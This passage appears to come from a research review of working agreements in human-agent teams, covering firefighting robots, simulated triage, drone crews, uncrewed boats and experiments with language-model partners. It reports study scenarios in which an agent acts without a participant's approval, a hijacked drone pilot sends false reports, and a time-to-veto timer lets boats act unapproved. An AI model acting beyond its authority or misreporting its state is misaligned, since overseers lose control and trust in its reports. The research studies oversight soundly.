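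The firefighters in Rotterdam thought it important to have explicit agreements about communication and task allocation, including with robots. Team leaders differed in the terms they wanted, which supports letting them edit the agreements. Mioch and colleagues report that the robot showed the desired adaptive behaviour and that the tests led them to refine the model. The exercises are good evidence that the model could express terms firefighters cared about and that a working system could carry them out.

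Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues give no evidence on whether the agreements affected team performance. They describe no comparison with teams that had no agreements, and give no figures for the agreements' effect on search times or errors. They also don't say how many firefighters used the agreements. Because the testing was iterative, the researchers could repair a bad notification rule between exercises. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the exercises less useful as a controlled test.

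The November evaluation also exposed a practical weakness in agreements with conditions, which depend on the software detecting when a condition is met. An agreement to tell the leader when a search ends, for example, cannot take effect if the software does not detect the end of the search. The system was supposed to recognise from speech and sensor data when somebody started or finished a task, but speech recognition did badly, partly because the researchers had little data to train it on and the users improvised in a language they did not speak fluently. The start and stop signals for tasks never went off, and team members had to update the task list by hand.

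The researchers later analysed two of the missions to estimate what working signals would have achieved:

| Mission | Tasks and updates that people entered | Share the software would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|
| First analysed | 23% | 73% |
| Second analysed | 56% | 88% |

The software would have been a large improvement on busy people typing updates, but it would still have missed about one update in four on the first mission and one in eight on the second. Firefighters warned that a list with errors could cause serious confusion, and so could agreements that depend on it. A leader who expects a message at the end of every search may take silence to mean that the search is continuing.

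### Team design patterns

A single obligation covers one piece of behaviour, so the Dutch researchers use team design patterns to describe a whole division of work. These are reusable templates with a diagram, a list of requirements, and expected advantages and disadvantages. In the diagrams, people and agents lift blocks that represent tasks, and two figures lifting the same block do the task together. A dashed line shows that one is observing the other, and arrows lead from one phase of the work to the next.

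Patterns let designers compare arrangements before they write detailed terms. But a pattern such as "the agent passes difficult cases to the human" is incomplete until someone defines "difficult", and much of the team's behaviour depends on that definition.

The thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* used patterns to present agreements to the people who might work with them. In its scenario, a change in the weather endangers a firefighter. The agreements determine whom the agent notifies, what form the notification takes, and whether a robot takes over the firefighter's task. Eleven specialists in human-agent teams and thirteen professional firefighters rated the patterns and the agreements. The thesis concludes that tailoring the agent's notifications and behaviour would probably improve team performance significantly.

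That conclusion is the raters' prediction. A separate computer simulation showed that software could exchange the information and transfer the task, but no firefighters carried out the mission with and without the agreements. Experienced firefighters can identify terms that would never work at a fire, but they are less able to predict how often they would miss a notification while wearing breathing apparatus in heavy smoke.

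### Who decides which patient gets a bed

Researchers have tested the patterns most thoroughly in medical triage, the sorting of patients by their need for care. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital with too few beds during a pandemic. A person and a software agent had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients deteriorated while they waited, so a slow decision could also do harm. The three patterns differed in when the human decided.

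| Pattern | When the human decides | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | As each patient comes up | Gives advice and estimates the chances of survival |
| Dynamic task allocation | When the agent passes on a patient, or the human takes one back | Decides for the other patients |
| Supervised autonomy | Beforehand, by answering questions about values | Decides for every patient while the human watches |

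Under the last two patterns, the agent scored each patient. Severe symptoms were worth 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. In a questionnaire, the human could give priority to patients by age, profession, gender and whether they had children. Each priority added 0.25 points for patients who matched it and subtracted 0.25 for those who did not. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and one from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

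Suppose a doctor states a priority on all four questions. A patient with average symptoms who matches three of the priorities scores 2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5 and qualifies for intensive care. A patient with severe symptoms who matches none scores 3 − 1 = 2 and goes to the ward. The doctor may never have meant personal characteristics to outweigh severity. Each answer can look reasonable on its own, and their combined effect appears only when the agent adds them up.

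The rule for passing patients to the doctor also had a gap. The agent was meant to leave moral decisions to the doctor, and it did so when two patients had the same score and only one bed remained. If two severely ill patients differ only in age and the doctor has given priority to the young, their scores are 3.25 and 2.75. Because the scores are not tied, the rule does not send the patients to the doctor, although age alone determines who gets the last bed. The doctor could take the decision back, but only after noticing it.

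Seven health professionals each triaged 16 patients alone and another 16 under each pattern, always in the same order. A technical fault kept one of them from trying dynamic task allocation. The researchers interviewed the professionals but did not compare how well the teams performed. Three preferred decision support, and two more wanted to combine it with dynamic task allocation.

With decision support, the professionals made every decision themselves and felt responsible and in control. Yet many treated disagreement from the agent as a reason to change their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the pooled choices of ten non-experts.

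Participants felt that dynamic task allocation was faster, and they all valued being able to overrule the agent. But five of them found it hard to keep track of the whole situation, because patients assigned to the agent took beds that their own patients might need. This helps explain why dividing the work brought less relief than standing roles did in the Air Force test, where each teammate had separate vehicles. Under supervised autonomy, participants were uncomfortable because they could not overrule the agent, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions.

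In a larger experiment, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 21 people from outside medicine. All began without an agent and then worked under the three patterns in random order, which removed the problem of the fixed sequence. Each group of 16 patients had three intensive care beds and six ward beds. A medical expert had judged beforehand which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

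Participants felt more engaged, had more control and complied better with the guidelines when the agent advised them or they assigned patients to it than when it made all the decisions. But they reported a lower moral burden when the agent decided alone.

Compliance with the guidelines measures what the teams did, so it is stronger evidence than interviews or ratings. But it doesn't establish that human involvement caused the better decisions. The autonomous agent combined the guidelines with each participant's personal values, and where the two differed, following the participant would have meant departing from the guidelines. A different scoring formula might have changed the result. The experiment also compared divisions of authority, and had no condition in which people worked with the same agent without knowing its rules.

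*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* gives similar evidence from simulated firefighting. Its 72 participants worked with agents that divided moral decisions between themselves and the human. Moral trust, agreement with the agent and human control were higher when the agent was less autonomous. These outcomes matter if a person must answer for the decisions, but they don't show how well the team fought the fire. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, a focus group of five experts discussed how researchers could use situation awareness and performance as more objective measures of part of human control.

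### Reducing an agent's authority after it oversteps

An agreement that people can revise should be most useful after something has gone wrong. Kroon (2025) tested one such revision in a master's thesis at Delft, *Put Words into Action*. Thirty participants each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two agents, one that moved freely and one that the participant controlled directly. About a third of the way through, the free-moving agent began to act without the participant's approval.

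The agent then promised one group that it would do better. With the other group, it made the same promise, but also lowered its own level of automation and let the participant restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Kroon measured trust at three points and found no significant difference between the two ways of repairing it. Participants' comments suggested that the agents' communication and shared understanding with the human did not match what people expected of a team.

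The result does not show that the two repairs work equally well, because the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the groups were the same size, each had fifteen people, and a simple comparison of two such groups can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

Trust is also an incomplete measure of whether reducing an agent's authority works. A lower level of automation can prevent the agent from repeating the offence, whether or not the participant's trust recovers, while a promise leaves the agent able to repeat it. Some lasting distrust may be sensible after an agent has acted without approval. A later experiment could test whether the revision helped the team by giving the agent more chances to overstep, then counting its unauthorised actions and measuring any time the team lost to additional approvals.

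### Mixed levels for uncrewed boats

Revising terms during a mission takes time that a crew may not have. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that would suit different stages of a decision from the start. Their case was a naval operator supervising several uncrewed boats on surveillance.

The Dutch researchers began with two uniform patterns. Under task delegation, the automation proposed tasks and the operator selected among them. Under goal delegation, the operator set goals, the automation chose and started the tasks, and the operator could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts judged an interface for each pattern in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat. Each pattern had strengths in different situations, so neither was better throughout.

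The researchers then designed a mixed pattern. The automation gathers and interprets information largely on its own, while the operator can inspect the details. It ranks possible actions and gives reasons, but the operator can overrule the ranking or create another action. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but needs approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions.

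Two other experts judged this version, and the evaluations favoured different levels of automation for different stages. The study was a design consultation with four experts, in which different people judged the uniform and mixed patterns, and it did not measure performance. Van Tuijn and colleagues say the mixed pattern's claimed benefits, including faster responses and lower workload, still need evaluation, and they warn that operators may become confused about which mode is in force.

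Their detailed design contains a likely source of that confusion. It describes safety-critical actions as "human-approved", but allows the system to proceed after explicit approval or "the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". If the operator is busy when the interval expires, the boat acts without approval. This mode is labelled management by consent but works as management by exception. Designers can lock critical tasks to it before the mission, but if the timer still runs, the lock does not guarantee approval. Writing the term as a prohibition would force designers to choose between "the boat must not act until the operator approves" and "the boat must not act until the operator approves or 30 seconds have passed".

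## Simulated teams and what breaks their coordination

A careful reader can find the flaw in the boats' consent timer on paper, but some problems appear only when people and a machine work together. A message may arrive too late, for example, or an agent may misunderstand it. Researchers study these problems in testbeds, where they can expose every team to the same problem and record how each team responds.

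### The main testbeds

The Air Force's IMPACT station let researchers vary who assigned the tasks. The table shows what they can vary in four other kinds of testbed.

| Testbed | The team's task | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation at Arizona State University | A pilot, a navigator and a photographer take reconnaissance photos | Who or what fills each role, which messages get through, what each screen shows |
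| NeoCITIES | Players send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a town | Which emergencies occur, which crews each player controls, whether an agent takes a role |
| Simulated search and rescue | A team looks for victims in a dangerous building | Whether a person or a robot guides the team, and when the guide speaks |
| Overcooked | Two players make and deliver onion soup against the clock | How the agent chooses its actions, and how fast it acts |

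The drone simulation is useful for studying duties to notify, because each member has information the others need. Researchers can use NeoCITIES to study how teams divide and lend resources. In the research version of Overcooked, players usually can't talk, so they have to work out who does what by watching each other.

The technical report *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) sorts testbeds into those developed for research and those built on commercial or open-source games. Reusing an existing testbed saves money and makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but a few tasks then shape much of what researchers know about teams.

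### Which teams researchers study

Chung, Holder and colleagues, in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, examined 25 testbeds used in 68 studies. They classified the teams on nine dimensions, including who leads, how much the members depend on one another, who communicates with whom, and how long the team lasts. A large share of the studies used one person and one agent. The person usually led, and the way the team worked changed little over time.

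A larger survey led by Chung found the same pattern. It covered 103 testbeds from 235 studies, according to Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025). Fifty-eight testbeds had one human and one agent, and only eight had several of each. Only two allowed either a human or an agent to lead.

These gaps limit what the experiments can show about agreements. In a two-member team, a duty to notify has only one possible recipient, but an agreement for a crew of three must specify who gets the message and who passes it on if that person is busy.

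In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of gap in 133 human-computer interaction studies. Researchers had concentrated on roles and coordination and paid little attention to how teams form or improve over the long term. People would normally write an agreement while a team is forming and revise it as the team gains experience, so these studies provide the least evidence about the stages that matter most for agreements.

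Across the 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, researchers examined performance most often, and team processes less often than trust, explainability or decision-making. A low performance score shows that a team did badly, but not whether anyone noticed the problem. In the drone simulation, researchers can check this without stopping the mission by adding an unexpected target or blocking a message and seeing whether the right people respond.

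### A crew of three and one drone

In the drone simulation, the pilot controls the aircraft's height, speed and course. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions at each point on it. The photographer operates the camera. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

A good photo takes three exchanges. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer tells the others whether the photo is good. Without that last message, the pilot doesn't know whether to fly on or stay.

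*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes two experiments done to prepare for a computer pilot. The first compared ten teams that talked over headsets with ten that used text chat, which software could handle more easily than speech. The two groups' scores did not differly significantly. But recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text, and chat teams did better when this delay was shorter. An agent could therefore send a report within a ten-second deadline, and its teammates might still not open it for another ten seconds. This suggests that teams using chat should also be required to acknowledge messages, although the experiment did not test such a requirement.

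In the second experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the 20 teams that the pilot was a computer. The two groups had almost identical scores, 256 and 259. Teams with the supposed computer made more suggestions, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues took the increase as a sign that people want more control over a machine, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, more than 90% of the suggestions came from the navigator and photographer. Afterwards, 90% of the supposed computer's teammates said they had suspected that the pilot was human, though the question was leading.

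As the teams in the second experiment matured over five missions, members volunteered their status more often and seemed to ask for each other's less. Giving teammates information before they ask for it, known as information pushing, saves them from having to notice that something is missing, write a question and wait for the answer.

### The synthetic pilot

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the computer pilot with ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought. The pilot had a vocabulary of 58,000 words and could handle misspellings. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points out of 1,000 as a pilot, above the human average of about 767.

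Cooke and colleagues then had thirty teams fly five missions each. In ten teams, the synthetic pilot flew with two human participants. In another ten, all three members were inexperienced participants. In the remaining ten, a trained experimenter flew the aircraft, following a script for giving and requesting information at the right time.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Expert human pilot |
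|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the synthetic pilot had a slightly higher overall score than the inexperienced human teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The synthetic pilot's teams were significantly less efficient at each target. Teams with the expert scored 60% higher than the inexperienced teams and were the only ones to improve over the missions. Teams with the synthetic pilot scored lower on the last mission than on the first.

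The synthetic pilot's own score was 281 points lower with people than with software partners. The conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that working with people was harder for the program than flying the aircraft.

The comparison may also overstate the program's performance. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they sent clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. Someone deciding whether to use such a pilot would want those failures counted.

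### Did people stop sharing information too?

The synthetic pilot often failed to offer information when its teammates needed it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) report that this seemed to lead the human members to share less and adapt less too. The expert pilot appeared to have the opposite effect. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that teammates come to match one another in what they communicate and when.

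The message counts only partly support this account. Teams with the synthetic pilot gave fewer status updates and repeated their requests more often, which Cooke and colleagues interpreted as asking for information more than offering it. But these teams also asked about each other's status less than the other teams did. They made 5.5 such inquiries in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while inquiries in the inexperienced human teams fell from 14.2 to 7.4. Teams with the synthetic pilot seem to have communicated less in both directions. A pilot that sent few messages would also lower a team's total, even if the two people shared as much as usual.

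The instructions may also have contributed. Because the program couldn't understand everything people might type, the researchers gave its teammates a template for writing to it. This template was a small working agreement about communication, and it may have discouraged messages that didn't fit. According to the editorial *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, Bibyk and colleagues found that instructions and examples can strongly influence how a team communicates. People's beliefs about what an agent can do may also restrict what they say to it.

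People might volunteer changes of plan more often if a template included a line for them. This is a guess, because Cooke and colleagues did not compare templates.

In the 30-team experiment, the synthetic pilot's teams overcame fewer unexpected events than the inexperienced human teams, but the difference was not significant. Both did much worse than the expert's teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, attributes low scores for situation awareness in mixed teams to agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate, but inexperienced people evidently have trouble anticipating each other's needs too.

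### A navigator that waits for a question

*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue simulation in which pairs of participants searched a virtual building for victims in three-minute trials. One participant was the mission commander and the other watched for dangerous gas. Their navigator was sometimes a member of the research staff and sometimes a robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. Both kinds of navigator gave directions only when someone asked, "Navigator, do you have any suggestions?"

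The teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot, which was not a significant difference. But with the robot, they stopped for about six seconds to discuss what to do, compared with one second with the human. Commanders also trusted the robot less, although it gave the same information.

Both navigators were in effect working under an agreement that prohibited information pushing, so they could not volunteer directions. Spenceley and Mehta did not test a navigator that could, so their experiment can't show how the prohibition affected performance. It does show that the same rule can work differently depending on who follows it. A commander who doubts the robot may stop to discuss each answer, so volunteering more directions could cause more stops. A robot that gave a brief reason with each direction might do better, but this is speculation.

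### Training people for a pilot that fails

Simulated failures let researchers see what a team does when its routine stops working. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier drone experiment in which researchers compared the three most effective teams with the three least effective. Teams had to share information quickly between workstations when equipment failed. If the autonomous pilot failed, people had to notice and keep trying to communicate with it.

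Johnson and colleagues designed a training programme for each need and tested the programmes on 30 new teams. Ten teams received each programme, and ten received ordinary training. Participants believed that the pilot was a computer, but a confederate played the role from another room.

- **Coordination training** encouraged people to share essential information. During one practice mission, the pilot also set an example by sending or requesting missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
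- **Calibration training** taught people the agent's limits. The researchers said that it was still in development and prone to mistakes. In practice it answered one message late, and a researcher prompted the participants to send the message again.

All the teams then flew five missions with a pilot that followed the same ordinary script, so any difference between the groups had to come from the training. This makes the experiment a better test of entrainment than the earlier one.

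Teams with coordination training volunteered more information for each request they made than either of the other groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than teams with ordinary training and overcame more of the pilot's failures. One practice mission with a prompt partner, along with advice to share information, changed how people worked for the rest of the day. The training did not help them with equipment failures, perhaps because these required new exchanges and the teams had practised only routine ones.

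Teams that had learned the pilot agent's limits kept more of their trust in it, as measured by their rating of the statement "I trusted the pilot". A longer questionnaire showed no such effect, and these teams overcame no more of the pilot's failures than teams with ordinary training. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so people who knew it might fail still had to rely on it or give up.

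Coordination training helped with pilot failures, an unexpected benefit that needs to be confirmed in another experiment. The researchers had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with pilot failures, but the results contradicted both predictions.

The disappointing result of calibration training may be the more useful one for writing a working agreement. It suggests that listing the agent's weaknesses will not improve performance unless people can act on them. In this simulation, that might have meant letting the navigator take over the steering. This is an inference, since no team had that option.

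### What a duty to report would and would not fix

The missions included eight kinds of failure. The first two columns of the table describe them as Johnson and colleagues set them up. The terms in the last column are inferences, because the researchers did not test them.

| Failure | What happened | Term that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's data lost | The photographer could no longer see the flight information | The photographer must report the loss, and the pilot must then send the readings |
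| Pilot's data lost | The pilot could no longer see the flight information and asked for it | A named teammate must answer |
| Communication cut | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | The navigator must pass messages on |
| Power failure | All six of the team's workstation screens went off and came back one after another | Everyone must share target settings before they need them |
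| Repeated question | The pilot did not understand a message and kept asking for the same information | The pilot must say which part it cannot interpret |
| Wrong settings | The pilot misunderstood a message and flew at the wrong height and speed | The pilot must repeat the settings back before using them |
| Combined failure | The pilot lost its height and speed readings and left the target too soon | The pilot must not leave until the photographer confirms the photo |
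| Hijacking | The pilot flew toward an enemy position while sending false reports | The navigator must check the course independently |

A duty to report problems is enough only for the first failure, and even then somebody has to respond. When the pilot lost its data, it told the others by asking for the readings, so another report would have added nothing. The team needed to know who should reply.

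The duty to report problems fails when the party that has it hasn't detected the problem. A pilot that has misunderstood a message treats its settings as correct and reports nothing. If it must repeat the settings back, the photographer can catch the mistake. But this adds a message at every target, even when nothing has gone wrong, and a busy photographer may stop reading these messages carefully.

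The hijacking is a harder case because the agent's reports were false. An agreement that relies on the machine to report its own failures is weakest when someone else controls it, and a stricter duty to report would only have produced more false messages. The team needed a check that didn't depend on the pilot, and people who knew to contact the intelligence staff if the course looked wrong.

### Four fixed levels of permission

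The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* varied what the machine could do, whereas the agreements so far concern what teammates tell each other. Each of 41 participants oversaw four simulated drones in four five-minute missions, one at each level of automation described in the introduction. The drones found soldiers, and each one had to be marked as friendly, enemy or neither. At the end, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a convoy.

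In every mission, the drones missed two targets. Except in the manual condition, where they did not classify targets, they also labelled two wrongly.

| Outcome | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
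| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The consent and veto conditions produced significantly better identification, less stress and lower workload than the manual and advice conditions. The gain in accuracy amounted to about one extra target per mission. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures.

Participants corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels as the level of automation rose. Under veto, they corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest missed targets. The team's overall score was similar under veto, but the drones did most of the work. If the drones had been right less often than about 92% of the time, the team might have scored much lower under veto than under the other agreements.

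Ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Participants could take photos themselves, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. They did this most under advice, although the overall test of trust and distrust narrowly missed significance. The researchers removed six people with extreme scores on these two measures before the analysis, so the results provide little evidence about operators who trust the drones unusually much or little. Ratings of team coordination hardly varied, and between 10% and 20% of participants skipped the question.

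The route results favor advice, but they rest on very few errors. Even the largest difference, four errors against none, could be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.125).

Surprisingly, participants' workload was almost the same when the drones suggested an answer for each target as when they gave no suggestions, and participants rated advice as significantly less effective than manual control. With advice, they still had to select the answer themselves, while under consent they only had to confirm or change one. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* also found no significant difference in workload between the two lower levels of automation. People may not find automation helpful when they still have to do every step themselves.

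The wording of the messages may also account for part of the difference between advice and consent. Participants read that a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy under advice, and that it had "marked" the target as an enemy under consent. Some may have doubted the first wording more readily.

The experiment compared four fixed levels of permission. The researchers explained all four to every participant beforehand, and no participant could change the terms or worked with a drone whose permissions were unknown. The results can therefore help someone choose which permission to write into an agreement, but they can't show whether having the agreement improves performance. On this evidence, consent is a reasonable choice for classifying targets when the person has time to look at each one. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts while approving the automation's actions under time pressure,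 which is a reason not to extend that choice to every task.

### Slowing an agent to human speed

Consent and veto determine whether a machine may act, but not how fast. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested the effect of an agent's speed in the game Overcooked. Their agent had learned to play by practising with copies of itself. In one study, 91 people played with the agent at its normal speed, which let it act on every frame of the game. In another, 85 people played with the same agent slowed to the intervals at which humans act. The researchers also had results from 62 pairs of humans and from pairs of agents.

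When the agent ran at full speed, people did more than it did in all three jobs: putting onions in the pot, plating the soup and delivering it. When the agent was slower, the team divided the work more clearly, with the agent concentrating on onions and people doing more of the plating. Nobody had assigned these roles, and the agent chose its actions the same way as before.

Clearer roles did not make the mixed teams better than human ones. To compare them, Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed team's score by that of the better uniform team:

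*mixed team's score ÷ the higher of the human pairs' score and the agent pairs' score*

A result above 1 would mean that mixing people and agents had helped. The result was 0.13 with the agent at full speed and 0.75 with it slowed to human speed. Part of this rise came from a weaker comparison, because slowing the agent also lowered the score of the agent pairs, which had been the highest at full speed. Even at human speed, mixed teams delivered significantly less soup than pairs of humans.

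The results for the two speeds also come from separate studies with different participants. The agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so its training did not cover slow human partners. An agent trained with partners of many speeds might not need slowing down.

The finding still suggests that timing may belong in an agreement. The Dutch agreements had deadlines, which stop an agent from acting too late. An agreement could also set a minimum interval between actions, or require the agent to wait until its partner has finished a step. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't include working agreements. Telling people at the start that the agent would handle the onions might have produced the same roles without slowing the agent, which would be easy to test.

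Faster is sometimes better. In the drone simulation, people learned good habits from a pilot that prompted them after 20 seconds instead of 60. A sensible agreement might therefore require an agent to share information early but pace the actions that a person has to follow, though no experiment has yet combined the two.

### From the pilot's script to a written duty

The strongest argument for a written duty to share information rests on the expert pilot in the drone simulation. One step of that argument was observed, and the other three are inferred.

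Teams with the expert pilot scored higher than the others, possibly because the expert shared and requested information on time. The expert was also better at flying, which may explain part of the gain. The training experiment makes the information-sharing explanation more plausible. All its teams flew with a pilot that followed the same script, yet those that had practised timely sharing worked more efficiently than those with ordinary training.

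The second inference is that a software agent could follow the expert's script equally well. Much of the script was to send or request particular items at particular points, which a program can do. But a program also has to interpret the replies, which the synthetic pilot had trouble doing. Current language models would do this far better than the ACT-R pilot did.

The third is that people would benefit from knowing the script. The participants who flew with the expert had no written copy of it, so their results show the value of a pilot that behaves well, but not what an agreement would add. Knowing that the pilot always asks for missing settings might let the navigator concentrate on the route. It might also make the navigator less diligent about sending settings unprompted, which would undo the habit that the training created.

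The drone simulation could separate these possibilities if every team's pilot followed the expert's script but only half of the teams had read it. Later in the session, the pilot would leave out one scripted request. If the teams that had read the script noticed the omission sooner, the written duty would have helped beyond the effect of the pilot's good behaviour. If they kept waiting for the request, the written duty would have made them worse at covering for a teammate.

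## Teams with language-model partners

People who flew with the synthetic pilot had to use a template to write to it. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to respond to ordinary language, so a team can write its agreement without a template, as it would for a new colleague. The agent can read the agreement, ask what a term means and suggest a better one.

The agent can also misread the agreement. Suppose the invented security base tells its dispatch agent, "If the fence alarm sounds, send a free drone," and one drone is flying home from patrol with half its battery left. A conventional program would decide whether that drone is free by applying the same definition every time, even a poor one. A language model has to interpret the word and may interpret it differently tomorrow, but it can ask what the team meant. At the expert workshop behind *Developing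 Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, one participant imagined an agent that couldn't tell whether something was gluten free, and said "that is a moment to check with the user".

A rule written in plain words also constrains the machine less reliably. The Dutch researchers connected each prohibition to a variable in the robot's control program, but a language model given a prohibition in words can interpret it correctly and still break it.

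Three recent experiments put language models into working groups. They varied whether an AI took part but kept its instructions the same, so none tests a working agreement. They do show how people and a language model divide the work when nobody has decided how to divide it for them, which helps in deciding what an agreement should cover.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day on real product problems from their own business unit, randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. The two talked over Microsoft Teams, and one of them, chosen at random, shared a screen and submitted the solution.

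The AI was a tool built on GPT-4. It had no assigned role, and people used it by writing prompts. Everyone who had access to it received an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts. The paper's title suggests that the tool was a teammate, but it hardly was by the definition in O'Neill's review.

Experts rated the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from. The table gives the average gain, in standard deviations, over people who worked alone without AI.

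| Group | Solutions | Gain in quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | Baseline | 381 words |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 412 words |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 886 words |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 925 words |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). A human colleague added almost nothing to the average score of someone who already had AI. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth more often than individuals with AI, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.06), so a colleague may have helped produce outstanding solutions, but the evidence is weak.

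The solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, and raters may have mistaken detail for quality. The groups with AI also had an extra hour of training, so the experiment measures the effect of the tool and the training together.

Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still developed better ideas, because their ideas were better to begin with.

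An agreement in which the AI proposes ideas and people choose among them might change little for some participants, who may already have been choosing without the AI's help. The researchers suggest that people may judge ideas less well when they did not fully work them out themselves. If so, reserving the choice for people would not restore their judgement. The researchers also suggest that the AI's habit of agreeing may have made people less critical. A rule requiring the AI to argue against each idea might reduce that effect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

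Participants with the same tool and training divided the work in very different ways. In many final solutions, the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences. In others it had written none, and people had apparently used it to brainstorm or check their thinking. Participants chose these approaches themselves, so comparing their results would not show which was better. To find that out, researchers would have to assign the approaches at random.

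### A partner that can edit the work

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more freedom to act. They randomly assigned 2,234 participants to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either an AI (1,258 people) or another person (976 people). Participants had 40 minutes and produced 11,024 advertisements in total.

The AI ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to send a message, write or edit text, choose or generate an image, or wait. Its input included the participants' task description, the current advertisement, the chat and its own earlier actions. The researchers also had it answer questions about the state of the collaboration, partly to stop it from repeating the same message.

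The working agreement, in effect, was that the AI could do everything except submit an advertisement, which the software prevented. Nobody assigned the partners separate roles. The researchers did not tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner identified it correctly.

People with an AI partner each produced 50% more advertisements than people in human pairs. This comparison doesn't count the AI as a worker, and a human pair has two workers. The totals imply that a person with an AI produced about 5.8 advertisements and a human pair about 7.7. The AI therefore raised output per worker, but a second person would have raised the team's total by more. Approval rules may also have slowed the human pairs, because both members had to confirm each submission, whereas the AI had no part in submitting.

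Ju and Aral did not include people working alone, so they could not measure how much the AI added to what one person would have done.

Separate raters scored the advertisements on seven-point scales. They rated text from teams with an AI 0.33 points higher than text from teams without one, and images 0.13 points lower. The AI teams' advertisements also resembled one another more. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in click rates, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. The better text and the worse images seem to have roughly cancelled out.

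People treated the AI more like a subordinate than a colleague. Those working with the AI sent 62% more messages than those working with a human, and a larger share of their messages was about the task. They also made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves. The AI did 58% of the text work, compared with an average of 50% for each partner in a human pair.

Some teams improvised an agreement in the chat. Ju and Aral quote one message from a team with an AI: "I'll work on the headline and you handle the image." If a participant wrote this to the AI, the team probably should have swapped the two tasks, since teams with an AI did better on text and worse on images.

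Participants who sent their AI partner a larger share of task messages produced better advertisements, but in human pairs a larger share was associated with worse ones. Those who delegated more to the AI had better text but not better images. These are correlations, and people who were good at the task may have given clearer instructions. The platform can randomise the AI's prompt, so researchers could test a division of work directly. They could assign the text to the AI and the images to the person in half the teams, and let the other half choose their own division.

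### A teammate that talks too much

An AI can also change how the people in a group treat each other. Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, studied 33 small groups of students at the University of California, Irvine. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the groups had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a gathering storm. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

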